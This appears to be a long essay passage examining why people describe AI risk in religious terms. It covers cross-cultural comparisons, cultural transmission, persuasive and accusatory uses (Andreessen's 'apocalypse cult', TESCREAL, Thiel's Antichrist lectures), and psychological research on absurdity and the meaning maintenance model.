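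Current warnings about AI often have equally short deadlines. Jacob Coxon's resignation statement, for example, gave humanity until the end of the decade. But the Yellow Turbans had a short deadline too, and the speed of recent AI progress gives people a nonreligious reason to set one. A feature of a warning suggests religious inheritance only if the speaker's evidence doesn't already explain it.

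### How people speak in Japan, China and India

If people inherit this vocabulary from religion, those from different religious traditions should describe the same danger in different words. The atomic bombings of Japan are a rough test. Survivors of Hiroshima often compared the burning city to hell. In Japanese Buddhism, hell is a place of torment from which the dead are eventually reborn, so the comparison does not imply that history is over.

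The second bomb exploded over the Catholic district of Nagasaki. At a memorial mass there in November 1945, Takashi Nagai, a Catholic doctor whose wife had died in the bombing, called the dead a burnt offering that God had accepted to end the war. Nagai meant this literally, and some other survivors found it offensive. A Buddhist could have called the bombing hell as easily as a Catholic could, but the burnt offering comes from the Bible, so Nagai, like Farrell at Trinity, was using the language of his own faith.

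Evidence about AI and robots points the same way, though less clearly. In 2006 Geraci suggested that Japanese engineers like building humanoid robots partly because Buddhism and Shinto find the sacred in physical things, while Americans who dream of uploading their minds draw on the Christian hope of leaving this body for a better one. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote in *The Buddha in the Robot* that robots have the buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. Geraci has also described engineers and scientists in southern India celebrating Ayudha Puja, a Hindu festival at which people bless their tools, including computers. These Japanese and Indian examples apply religious language and ritual to machines without predicting a day of judgement.

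Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, has argued that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers do not place humans above the rest of nature, and that Chinese discussions of AI therefore show less fear of humanity losing its position.

These examples are weak evidence because most concern ordinary robots and computers, which nobody expects to end the world, so the lack of apocalyptic language may only reflect the subject. Comic books and government policy for an ageing population have also had a large influence on how people in Japan see robots. A fair test would compare how people discuss superintelligence in Japanese, Chinese, Hindi and English. Even then, researchers would have to account for engineers everywhere watching the same American films and reading the same English-language books.

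### How people learn the words

Parents are the obvious candidates for passing these stories on, and psychologists have found good evidence that they pass on religious belief. *Mentalizing skills do not differentiate believers from non-believers* (Maij, van Harreveld and colleagues, 2017) compared two explanations of why some people believe in God. One is that believers are better at working out what others are thinking, which could make it easier to imagine an invisible mind. The other is that believers grew up seeing adults act on their faith, for example by praying every day or going to church every week.

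The study had more than 67,000 participants, but 65,561 of them were in a Dutch survey with no questions about childhood. The comparison is based on 588 people in the Netherlands and 797 in the United States. Both groups answered questions about their upbringing, empathy and autistic traits. The Americans also rated how intentional the movements of animated shapes looked.

On a scale from 0 (the factor does not help tell believers from atheists) to 1 (it separates them perfectly), childhood exposure scored 0.10 in both countries. The measures of mind-reading scored 0.002 in the Netherlands and 0.03 in the United States. An exploratory analysis raised the American figure to 0.08, but the extra effect did not appear in the European samples and may be a fluke.

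In another study, *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God*, how often young Americans' parents took part in religious rituals predicted the children's belief better than material security did. People outside the family may also matter. *Cultural transmission and religious belief* (Ishii and Watanabe, 2024) describes an earlier analysis of the World Values Survey in which the number of adults who showed religious commitment predicted what people believed.

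All of this concerns belief, but the third explanation is about language. Maij and colleagues did not record how people talked. An atheist whose parents went to church every Sunday would count against their theory of belief, yet might know the Book of Revelation by heart. If families also pass on religious vocabulary, people who have lost their faith should use more religious language about AI than people who never believed. Researchers could test this by asking AI engineers about their upbringing and comparing the answers with what the engineers have written.

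They might find no difference, because people can pick up religious words without a religious childhood. Oppenheimer got his line about death from studying Sanskrit as an adult. Chatbots are an extreme case, since they learn religious vocabulary entirely from text. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) examines two long conversations between Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It traces the model's religious imagery to scriptures, the writings of new religious movements, science fiction and the posts of little-known online communities.

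When Shanahan brought up Maitreya, the model's reply described a "prophesied World Teacher" who would help to create "a Pure Land on Earth". The Pure Land is Buddhist, but "World Teacher" is what Theosophists, members of a Western occult movement founded in 1875, called Maitreya. Shanahan had steered the conversation towards such themes, so it is not evidence of how often a chatbot would produce them unprompted, but it does show that religious words can spread far beyond the faith they came from. A programmer who has never opened a Bible can learn "apocalypse", "messiah" and "demon" from films and video games.

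## Fourth explanation: the words are chosen to persuade or discredit

According to the fourth explanation, people decide whether to use religious words based on how they want listeners to react. Almost everyone understands these words, and many are associated with a particular reaction. Calling a technology godlike encourages awe and perhaps investment, calling it a demon encourages alarm, and calling a group a cult encourages people to dismiss what it says. A speaker can get any of these reactions without believing in gods or demons.

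This explanation covers accusations, which the other three explain poorly. Someone who calls AI safety researchers a cult wants other people to stop listening to the researchers, and is probably not easing a fear of death or struggling to describe something vast.

People can choose a word for its effect without lying. A doctor who calls a patient's blood pressure a time bomb wants to frighten the patient, and may be right to. A speaker who has something to gain may therefore still be sincere.

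### Importance, recruits and money

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and technology, told Fauria that the fantasy made little money twenty years ago, whereas Sam Altman now has "a financial incentive" to say that AGI is close. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from an institute critical of the big AI companies, mocks chief executives for promising utopia "any day now" at a price of seven trillion dollars. Altman also used the phrase "magic intelligence in the sky" while discussing fundraising. Investors can't compare a product that is supposed to remake the world with rivals, as they could an ordinary product.

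Talk of danger can also make a company sound important. Max Tegmark described the heads of the four big American AI companies to Fauria as "modern-day prophets with four different versions of the Gospel". He said they all preach that AI is so dangerous they must build it themselves. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a similar point with a remark he attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann about Oppenheimer's regrets over the bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

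Promises of salvation can attract recruits too. The philosopher Émile Torres left evangelical Christianity and then embraced transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). One person's experience doesn't show that transhumanists chose their words to meet such a need. Moynihan suspects that some accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, say they welcome the end of humanity mainly to get attention.

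One weakness of the financial argument is that Altman can predict that AGI is close without using religious words. Mark Zuckerberg also had an AI business to promote when he called talk of creating God a turnoff. If using religious language and rejecting it both qualify as salesmanship, no evidence could count against the explanation.

### Raising the alarm

In October 2014, Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and suggested that governments might need to oversee the technology. The word "demon" was effective with the public, who still quote the line twelve years later, but it was less persuasive to experts. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru recalled that when people like Musk talked about AI as the devil, many in the field were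 "laughing at them".

Geoffrey Hinton came closer to stating a motive in 2025. In the interview in which he called AI "godlike", he told Fauria, "We're trying to wake people up." He hoped the public would then press politicians to act. But he was explaining why he gives warnings, and did not say he had chosen "godlike" for that purpose.

People who want attention for a warning can get it without religious language. Jacob Coxon's resignation statement contains no religious words, and other warnings aimed at the public are alarming without them. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI, everyone will die.

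### Andreessen's "apocalypse cult"

In June 2023, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) made the best-known accusation that AI risk is a cult. Andreessen wanted to influence policy. He wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023).

Andreessen argues that every important new technology sets off a moral panic, and that two kinds of people then demand regulation. Economists call them Baptists and bootleggers, after the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from selling it illegally. In his account, the Baptists in AI sincerely fear extinction. The bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out competitors, along with people who earn a living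 by warning about AI. Andreessen has a financial interest too, since his firm invests in AI companies and gains if governments don't regulate them.

He then asks why some of the warnings are so extreme. Part of his answer is that California produces thousands of cults and that "AI risk" has become one of them. As evidence, he copies Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserts AI terms in brackets, putting the arrival of AI next to the "coming fundamental transformation of society" and "AI bans" next to the "new, purified world" that rewards believers. The match is poor because millenarians look forward to the transformation, while people who want to ban advanced AI are trying to prevent it, and a world with such a ban might look much like today's.

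Andreessen uses religious language himself. He opens by saying he is "here to bring the good news", which is what "gospel" means, and promises every child an AI tutor with "the machine version of infinite love".

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs annotated the essay and pointed out that calling people cult members does not answer the question of whether AI will kill everyone. Jacobs shares Andreessen's conclusion, since he sees no plausible way that it could. Andreessen does offer one direct argument, that AI has no goals because it is no more alive than a toaster. Jacobs noticed that Andreessen had described the same technology as infinitely patient and compassionate a few pages earlier. *Why AI may not save the world*, a forum reply, objects that nobody knows what happens inside large language models and that Hinton and other leading researchers think AI could develop goals. *Savoring the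 AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from Point Nine, another venture capital firm, complains that Andreessen psychoanalyses his critics instead of addressing the issue.

The accusation became more serious in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. According to Religion News Service, Andreessen wrote the same day that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of Charles Manson. AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, and Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction". Few people would blame researchers for a stranger's crime just because the researchers were mistaken, but people might well blame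 them if they saw them as leaders of a cult.

Moynihan notes that critics use "secular religion", often as a simple insult, against climate scientists and "woke" politics as well as both sides of the AI debate. Just Tech's essay is more polite but similarly dismissive. It concludes that AI warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy" because they resemble older prophecies, though whether that follows is a separate question.

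### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres accuse a much wider group. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements that they think drive the race to build AGI:

- **Transhumanism** aims to improve human bodies and minds with technology.
- **Extropianism** was an organised transhumanist movement of the 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism** holds that the singularity would be good and that people should help bring it about.
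- **Cosmism** looks forward to merging with technology and spreading through space.
- **Rationalism** grew up around LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason.
- **Effective altruism** applies similar methods to ethics and charity.
- **Longtermism** makes the far future a key moral priority.

Torres told Truthdig that the acronym began as a way to save space, because listing the movements each person was linked to made the paper unmanageable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, had links to many of them.

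Gebru and Torres mainly argue in that paper that the drive to build AGI is rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. They also accuse the movement of choosing words for effect, using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability", but the words they quote are secular.

In the Religion News Service article, Torres describes TESCREAL as in effect a "secular religion" that promises immortality and "a heaven in the literal heavens". On this view, people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up are in a dispute within this religion, a "clash of eschatologies". Torres, who once wrote alongside leading transhumanists, now identifies as an "ardent apostate".

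Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence, calls the framework "highly polemical" and says it leaves out parts of AI's history that don't fit. He also accuses Gebru and Torres of using social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that people have good reason to be upset about a movement this dangerous.

Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects to being grouped with Andreessen, who expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did. Many AI safety advocates think AI could kill everyone or make everyone immortal, and to Brennan "that seems like an important disagreement". Brennan also rejects Torres's claim that transhumanists such as Yudkowsky favour extinction. Much of that dispute is about what counts as survival. If people copied their minds into machines, Torres would say humanity had died out, but Brennan thinks a copy with the same memories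 and personality could still be the same person.

Globaia, which summarises the paper's definitions, notes that not everyone associated with these movements holds all of their views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to the movements. The practical links are easier to establish. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people in the field interested in AGI, and funders connected to effective altruism backed Anthropic. Historians could study this influence without deciding whether the movements are a religion. Calling them one mostly adds a judgement, though Torres, a former believer in both Christianity and transhumanism, seems to use the label sincerely.

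### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

The hardest case is Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. Thiel talks about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition gains power before Christ returns. He means this as theology, but he also uses it to argue against regulating AI. He gave four lectures on the subject in San Francisco in autumn 2025 and has since taken them to Paris, Rome and Nashville (Tuddenham, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*).

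His argument has five steps:

1. The Antichrist is a type of person who seeks to rule the whole world through a single state. In the Hoover Institution's *Part II*, half of a long interview, Thiel gives Nero and perhaps Napoleon as earlier examples.
2. Novels from around 1900 by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson imagine such a ruler but never explain how he wins power. The interviewer calls this a "plot hole", which Thiel thinks people can now fill.
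3. Fear of catastrophe fills it. Most people's default answer to existential risks is world government, so the Antichrist could take over by talking about "Armageddon nonstop", in Thiel's words to the New York Times, which Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, quotes.
4. People who demand worldwide limits on technology therefore help him without knowing it. The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) reports that Thiel called such critics "legionnaires of the Antichrist". His examples include Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg.
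5. Limits on AI would also cause conflict. Without growth, people fight over a fixed pool of resources, and AI is the only likely source of growth in the near future. Society should therefore accept more risk from it. *EA as Antichrist*, a reconstruction on the effective altruists' own forum, sets out this part.

The third step has some historical support. In 1946 leading atomic scientists contributed to the book *One World or None*. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II*, Thiel thinks their slogan and the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon are somehow the same question. The fourth step is much weaker, because a law that makes AI companies accept outside audits falls far short of creating a world state, and countries can sign a treaty without merging.

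Thiel has since used the argument against individuals. In July 2026 he and Sam Wolfe published their second essay on the subject in the religious journal First Things. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the essay's Antichrist as a kindly administrator who talks about safety, ethics and global coordination. The National Catholic Reporter reported that within two weeks Thiel had accused Pope Leo of being a Chinese communist agent and hinted in print that Pope Francis was an Antichrist figure. In Nashville that autumn, Thiel said that Leo and Barack Obama had taken up AI because opposing it is popular, much as his own critics say he chooses his words for effect.

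Several Christian writers reject Thiel's theology. According to Yuin Labs' *Termites*, the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro objected that Thiel treats any attempt to regulate AI as "a preparation for the reign of the Antichrist" and turns the Gospel into a tool of geopolitics. In Evangelicals Now's *The Antichrist?* (2026), the evangelical theologian Leonardo de Chirico accuses Thiel of mixing ideas about the end times with "post-democratic and plutocratic" politics. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that Thiel misunderstands Pope Benedict XVI, one of the main authorities in the July essay.

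Another objection concerns the *katechon*, a Greek word for the force that holds the Antichrist back in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians. Some thinkers identify it with governments that keep order by force. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* argues that nobody can use the work of René Girard, Thiel's teacher, to make such force holy, because Girard read the Bible as exposing violence. Yudkowsky also replied to Thiel, and Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* quotes him as saying that, as he understands it, authorities from several denominations consider Thiel's view incompatible with conventional Christian belief.

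Others doubt Thiel's motives. Arc summarises the lectures as teaching that the Antichrist is "anyone who opposes people like Peter Thiel". Lichtenberg points out that Thiel argued against regulation on political and economic grounds for thirty years before giving religious ones, and that his companies benefit from light regulation. However, Lichtenberg takes the theology seriously, and Thiel did not invent it for the fight over AI. Farrow writes in *Corrupting the Katechon* that an Austrian theologian introduced Thiel decades ago to the ideas of Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who wrote about the *katechon*. Thiel also discussed the *katechon* on Conversations with Tyler (2024), more than a year before the San Francisco lectures.

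Thiel's theology and his dislike of regulation are both old, so we can't tell from the dates which shaped the other. A better test is whether he ever applies the theology against his own interests. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, notes that he has technology that helps the state watch its citizens. Someone who sincerely feared a world state should worry about that business at least as much as about AI safety researchers. If Thiel uses the theology to condemn only other people's projects, it is reasonable to suspect that he has fitted it to his interests, perhaps without noticing.

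### In public and in private

If people choose religious words for their effect, they should use more of them in front of an audience than in private, and more when money or policy is at stake. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction. The large studies of environmental websites and Reddit posts covered only public writing. Researchers could compare people's speeches with their private messages, some of which have become public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They could also compare talks to investors with talks to engineers.

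The evidence so far is only scattered examples. Andreessen's essay fits the second prediction, because he wrote it when he thought Washington was about to act. So does Geraci's impression that apocalyptic language has spread as AI became profitable. But AI also became far more capable over the same period, and Geraci first noticed the language when there was little money in AI.

This explanation fits private uses of religious language less well. Truman compared the bomb to the fire of prophecy in a diary that remained unpublished for decades. Brennan has regularly attended parties where half the guests think the other half are "driving humanity extinct", and is used to friends talking apocalyptically. People in these conversations may be trying to persuade each other, but they are not raising money or lobbying a government.

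Thiel's lectures could count for or against this explanation. In Nashville, Smiley writes, guards made the audience hand over notebooks, pens and even Bibles, which seems unlikely to help win over the public. But he still had an audience, with a roped-off section for important guests, and the secrecy attracted attention. Evangelicals Now reports that the Antichrist became a viral topic in the Italian media because of Thiel's supposedly secret visit to Rome.

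Jokes and reluctant uses are harder to explain as persuasion. Scott Aaronson gained no obvious advantage from the pun "Mathocalypse". Brennan, explaining why rationalists dislike Andreessen, joked that Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran", which makes Brennan's own side sound more religious. Ray Kurzweil accepted the word "religion" for AI only when a reporter asked, which suggests he had not picked it for its effect.

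People who repeat religious language may choose it for its effect even when the original speaker didn't. War Department officials did this when they published Farrell's talk of doomsday and blasphemy. Reporters and editors make similar choices when they cover AI, and they are more likely to put a remark about gods in a headline than one about failure modes. The public may therefore hear far more religious language about AI than the people who build it use.

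## Why catastrophe can seem absurd

Many people who hear that a technology might end humanity find the idea absurd, so they feel neither fear nor awe. They may mean any of three things by "absurd". A claim can be absurd because it contradicts common sense, as "a computer program will kill everyone" does for most people on first hearing. An event can be absurd because it has no meaning, like a death that serves no purpose. A situation can be comically absurd because its parts don't belong together. A superintelligence that used up the planet to make paperclips would be absurd in all three senses.

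Hamer notes in *A Critique of Humoristic Absurdism* (2020) that "absurdism" in everyday speech suggests the comedy of Monty Python, but that very few philosophers of the absurd have treated it as a source of laughter.

Absurdity could lead people to use religious language in two ways. They may group a claim that defies common sense with myths and prophecies, because they have met such claims there before. And people who can find no meaning in a disaster may turn to religion because it offers one.

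### Judging a claim by how strange it sounds

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the "absurdity heuristic" in a 2007 post, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. People who use this mental shortcut judge a claim false because it doesn't resemble how things normally happen. Yudkowsky's examples were an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and machines thinking. The shortcut is usually reliable, but the idea of machines thinking already seems less absurd than the other examples.

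Yudkowsky described three situations in which the shortcut fails. Someone who can calculate a helium balloon's lift should trust the calculation that it will rise, even though most objects fall. People also go wrong when they ignore good evidence because the conclusion sounds silly. And over fifty years or so, what counts as normal changes too much for the shortcut to work. In 1913, prosecutors charged the inventor Lee de Forest with fraud for selling shares on the "absurd" promise that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic, which engineers achieved two years later.

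He also suspected that people object more strongly when they might be falling for a trick. Someone who reports seeing a little blue man in the street seems odd, but someone who asks for your wallet and promises that the little blue man will repay you in gold sounds like a swindler. Warnings about AI often come with a request for money or new laws, so they may provoke the same suspicion.

Yudkowsky went further, claiming that over the last few centuries people would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know" than by using the shortcut. A commenter objected that he was considering only the strange things that had come true. Another replied that calling something absurd is still a very risky bet, and gave an example. One way to score forecasters is to multiply the probabilities they gave to whatever happened. Suppose someone gives ten absurd-sounding predictions a 1% chance each,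 and one comes true. The score is 0.99⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.009. Someone who gave each prediction a 10% chance would score about 0.039, roughly four times as high.

But if "I don't know" means giving each prediction an even chance, it scores only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The overconfident sceptic's score is about nine times higher. Admitting ignorance would score better only if at least about 15% of the absurd-sounding predictions came true. Yudkowsky was right that people dismiss strange ideas too confidently, but his stronger claim depends on how many strange predictions fail, which he did not count.

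The strangeness of the atomic bomb misled an expert. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter on biases about global risks, recalls that Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Leo Szilard proposed using a chain reaction to build nuclear weapons. In Szilard's later account, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi how remote the possibility was. Fermi said ten percent, and Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Fermi's estimate was reasonable for early 1939, but he was wrong to treat a one in ten chance as too silly to investigate. He ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942.

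Some predictions of catastrophe sound strange and turn out to be wrong, as one did in 1910. Astronomers had detected cyanogen, a poisonous gas, in Halley's Comet and expected Earth to pass through the comet's tail that May. The New York Times reported that the French astronomer Camille Flammarion thought the gas might end all life, and some people bought pills to protect themselves. Other astronomers explained that the tail was far too thin to poison anyone, and May passed without harm.

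A person who laughed at both warnings would have been right about the comet and wrong about the bomb. To tell them apart, people needed to know how dense the comet's tail was and how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. Even established science can be a poor guide to what is possible. Yudkowsky claimed in a 2007 post that no event of the twentieth century had broken the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. A commenter pointed out that nuclear reactions do break the 1850s version, which did not count mass as a form of energy.

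Nobody has time to investigate every strange claim. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* describes a man who hears about evolution and decides that monkeys turning into humans is too absurd to consider further. He is clearly doing something wrong, but it is hard to give a rule that would have corrected him without also requiring people to investigate every absurd claim they hear.

### Extinction as a story

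Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter also describes how people think about disasters larger than any in recorded history. The worst so far, such as the Second World War and the 1918 flu, killed tens of millions of people. Yudkowsky noticed that when the subject was hundreds of millions of deaths, or extinction, people seemed to enter "a different mode of thinking". Some people who would never hurt a child wondered whether humanity deserved to survive. Others who would be outraged by a proposal to wipe out Britain could calmly discuss the deaths of everyone, including the British.

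He thinks this happens because people react to descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Extinction would include the deaths of their friends and children, but the phrase "end of the world" makes them think of "myth and dream, of prophecy and apocalypse". When they think this way, death no longer seems bad, detailed predictions seem to require no expertise, and whether the story ends happily seems a matter of taste.

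If Yudkowsky is right, religious vocabulary comes naturally to people who already think of extinction as a story. But the vocabulary could also lead them to think of it that way. Groves's remark after Trinity that the Pentagon was no longer a safe shelter has the opposite effect, because it makes the reader think of a particular building with people in it.

Yudkowsky called this an anecdotal observation and noted that psychologists had not yet run experiments on existential risk. In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a world at peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Most participants saw a bigger difference between peace and the first catastrophe than between the two catastrophes. More of them considered extinction uniquely bad when the researchers drew their attention to the long-term future. Most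 participants seem to have been counting deaths in the usual way, which doesn't look much like mythical thinking. But they were answering a structured question, and people may talk differently in conversation.

### A silent universe

Albert Camus opened *The Myth of Sisyphus* (1942) by calling suicide the only truly serious philosophical problem, because it raises the question of whether life is worth living. He thought that people demand meaning from a world that does not provide it. For him, the absurdity lies in this mismatch, rather than in people or the world alone.

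The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a different account in a 1971 essay, "The Absurd". People take their careers, their health and even their appearance seriously, but they can also look at their lives from outside, and from there everything they care about seems arbitrary. They can't answer this doubt or stop caring. On Nagel's account, it would not help if God told people what they were for, because they could doubt that purpose in the same way.

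Extinction would end the absurd as Camus understood it, because nobody would be left to demand a meaning. It also adds little to Nagel's version. To the common complaint that nothing we do now will matter in a million years, Nagel replied that, by the same reasoning, nothing that will be true in a million years matters now. Some actions also need no further purpose, such as taking an aspirin for a headache, which makes sense whether or not humanity survives the century.

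Many activities are less self-contained than taking an aspirin. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagined learning that everyone on Earth would die thirty days after one's own death, and argued that much of what people do would then seem pointless. A researcher looking for a cancer treatment that is decades away would have little reason to continue. Extinction therefore takes away sound purposes, and a person can notice the loss without looking at life from outside.

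A technology that could kill everyone also changes who faces the question Camus started with. Two days after the bombing of Hiroshima, he wrote in the newspaper *Combat* that humanity would have to choose between "collective suicide" and an intelligent use of science. A person considering suicide is deciding about one life, but a few governments could now decide for everyone. Camus ended the editorial by demanding a choice between hell and reason. He used the word "hell" although he did not believe in it and had argued at length against religious consolation. He was also writing to persuade readers, so the fourth explanation fits this case at least as well as a need for meaning does.

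Extinction caused by a badly designed machine is a particularly good example of a meaningless end. In ancient stories of apocalypse, somebody ends the world for a reason. The paperclip maximiser would end it for no reason a human could accept, and its designers would not have intended the result. Religious stories supply the intention and purpose that such a disaster lacks, which could make them attractive even to people who don't believe them.

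Philosophers have recommended at least three ways of living with the absurd. Camus chose defiance. The gods condemned his hero, Sisyphus, to push a rock up a hill forever, but Sisyphus scorns them and carries on. Nagel found this romantic and slightly self-pitying. He argued that if nothing matters, that doesn't matter either, and irony is a better response. Søren Kierkegaard, the nineteenth-century Danish philosopher, chose faith, although he thought God's command to Abraham to kill his son made no sense in human terms.

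Camus considered faith an evasion. Hamer likewise argues that a legitimate response to the absurd must accept both that people desire meaning and that reality disappoints this desire. This requirement rules out orthodox Christianity, which Hamer considers an escape. But Christians do not agree that reality disappoints the desire for meaning, so the requirement assumes part of what it is meant to prove.

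All three answers address a condition that nobody can change, but people may be able to prevent extinction, which makes irony a riskier response. Nagel's ironist still cares about life, but someone who looks at the human species from far enough away may start to wonder, like the people Yudkowsky met, whether it deserves to survive. Faith can lead a person to wait for God to act or to feel responsible for protecting creation. Defiance is the most obviously practical of the three. Yudkowsky ends his chapter in that spirit, admitting that he cannot feel humanity's future and adding, "All I can do is try to defend it." But Sisyphus has no hope of success, and people presumably need some hope to work on preventing a catastrophe.

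### The meaning maintenance model

Psychologists have turned some of these existentialist ideas into a testable theory, the meaning maintenance model. *The Frog in Kierkegaard's Beer* (Proulx and Heine, 2010) defines meaning as the relationships people expect between things. For example, people expect snow to be cold and to fall from clouds in winter, so warm snow from a bathroom pipe would threaten that meaning. According to the model, any violated expectation causes the same kind of unpleasant arousal, whether a person finds a live frog at the bottom of a beer mug or thinks about dying.

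People can deal with an anomaly in several ways. Someone shown a black four of hearts may see it as a four of spades. A more observant person may realise that someone has altered the deck and revise their expectations. But this takes effort, and sometimes nobody can make sense of what happened. People then commit more strongly to some other set of beliefs, which may be unrelated to the anomaly. On this view, the reactions that terror management theory attributes to fear of death and compensatory control theory attributes to powerlessness at least partly share a cause.

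The model may explain how absurdity leads to religious language. Most people expect machines to be tools and humanity to carry on, and a forecast of extinction by AI violates both expectations. Most couldn't quickly rebuild their picture of the world around it, so they might fall back on a framework that still seems solid, such as religion. This explanation fits believers well, but the model predicts that people will affirm beliefs they are already committed to, which for an atheist would mean science, country or morality.

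One possible way round this problem comes from an earlier study, *Connections From Kafka*, in which Proulx and Heine tested whether a threat to meaning also makes people better at finding new patterns. Participants who had read an absurd story by Franz Kafka were better at learning the hidden rules of an artificial grammar. An atheist unsettled by AI might similarly become quicker to see a pattern in events, and the apocalypse is a pattern that most people know. Nobody has tested that, and learning rules from strings of letters is very different from seeing a last judgement in the news.

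### Kafka, Monty Python and Magritte

Proulx, Heine and Vohs (2010), in *When Is the Unfamiliar the Uncanny?*, ran three experiments on how absurdity affects people. They drew on Sigmund Freud's idea that something feels uncanny when it is unfamiliar but appears in a familiar setting. Tourists in a strange country, by contrast, expect surprises and are less likely to find them disturbing.

In the first experiment, students read either Kafka's "An Imperial Message", in which a determined messenger never gets out of the emperor's palace, or Aesop's fable of the tortoise and the hare. They then rated how important their country of birth, nationality and first language were to their identity.

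The second experiment used a Monty Python parody of the Biggles books, adventure stories for boys about a fighter pilot. In the parody, the heroes take drugs and the Red Baron appears naked in their plane mid-flight. The researchers told some students to expect a parody and others to expect a real adventure story. A third group read an ordinary joke with a punch line. All the students then set bond for a prostitute, as the judges had in the first terror management experiments.

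In the third experiment, students either looked at one of three paintings, wrote about their own death or wrote about their favourite entertainment. The absurd painting was René Magritte's *The Son of Man*, in which an apple hides a man's face. The others were a landscape by John Constable and an abstract work by Willem de Kooning. Afterwards the students rated statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain", which measure a person's need for structure.

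| Experiment | People | Measure | Threat to meaning | Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parables | 52 | Cultural identity (3 to 27) | 21.0 (Kafka) | 18.2 (Aesop) | η² = 0.13 |
| Biggles | 90 | Average bond | $475 (parody presented as real) | $346 (presented as parody), $351 (ordinary joke) | d = 0.54 |
| Paintings | 124 | Need for structure (12 to 108) | 69.9 (Magritte), 66.0 (own death) | 56.9 (Constable), 53.0 (de Kooning), 57.2 (entertainment) | d = 0.95 |

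Here η² is the share of the variation in scores that the experimental condition accounts for, and *d* is the difference between groups in standard deviations.

The Biggles experiment is the most informative because two groups read the same words, and only those who expected a conventional story became harsher. The broken expectation, rather than the obscenity, seems to have caused the shock. If so, a warning of extinction should be most disturbing where readers least expect one. Resignation statements such as Jacob Coxon's are a familiar kind of document, and nobody expects them to forecast extinction. People who have discussed extinction for years should find such a forecast much less unsettling and have less need of religious language.

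The other two experiments are harder to interpret. Proulx and colleagues acknowledge that Kafka's parable is more defeatist than Aesop's and much less well known. The third experiment used only one painting of each kind, so the result might be about Magritte's apple rather than absurdity in general. It also found no significant difference between the effects of the painting and of thinking about death. Supporters of the model took this as evidence of a common cause, but with about 26 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

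### Later tests

No exact repeat of these three experiments seems to exist. The closest large test is *Experimental manipulation of uncanny feeling does not increase adherence to conspiracy theories* (Varet, Adam-Troian and colleagues, 2023). In five studies with 1,041 participants, the researchers exposed people to absurdist art and literature, then measured their belief in conspiracy theories. In a sixth, preregistered study, 266 people recalled an uncanny experience. The researchers found no robust sign that people compensated for the uncanny feeling by believing in conspiracies. They measured a different outcome from the 2010 experiments, so absurdity might still strengthen national identity or the need for structure. But conspiracy theories attribute confusing events to somebody's hidden plan, as many apocalyptic stories do, so this result is more relevant to religious language than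 a test of patriotism would be.

Some smaller studies support the model. In *The Common Pain of Surrealism and Death*, participants took either the painkiller acetaminophen or a placebo before writing about death or watching a surrealist film clip. Those on the placebo became more punitive towards lawbreakers, but those on the painkiller did not, as if the drug had dulled the discomfort. *Pupillometry and Hindsight Bias* reports two studies, with 44 and 50 students, in which arousal, measured by pupil size, predicted how much people compensated. It also notes that researchers rarely find such evidence, although arousal is supposed to drive the process.

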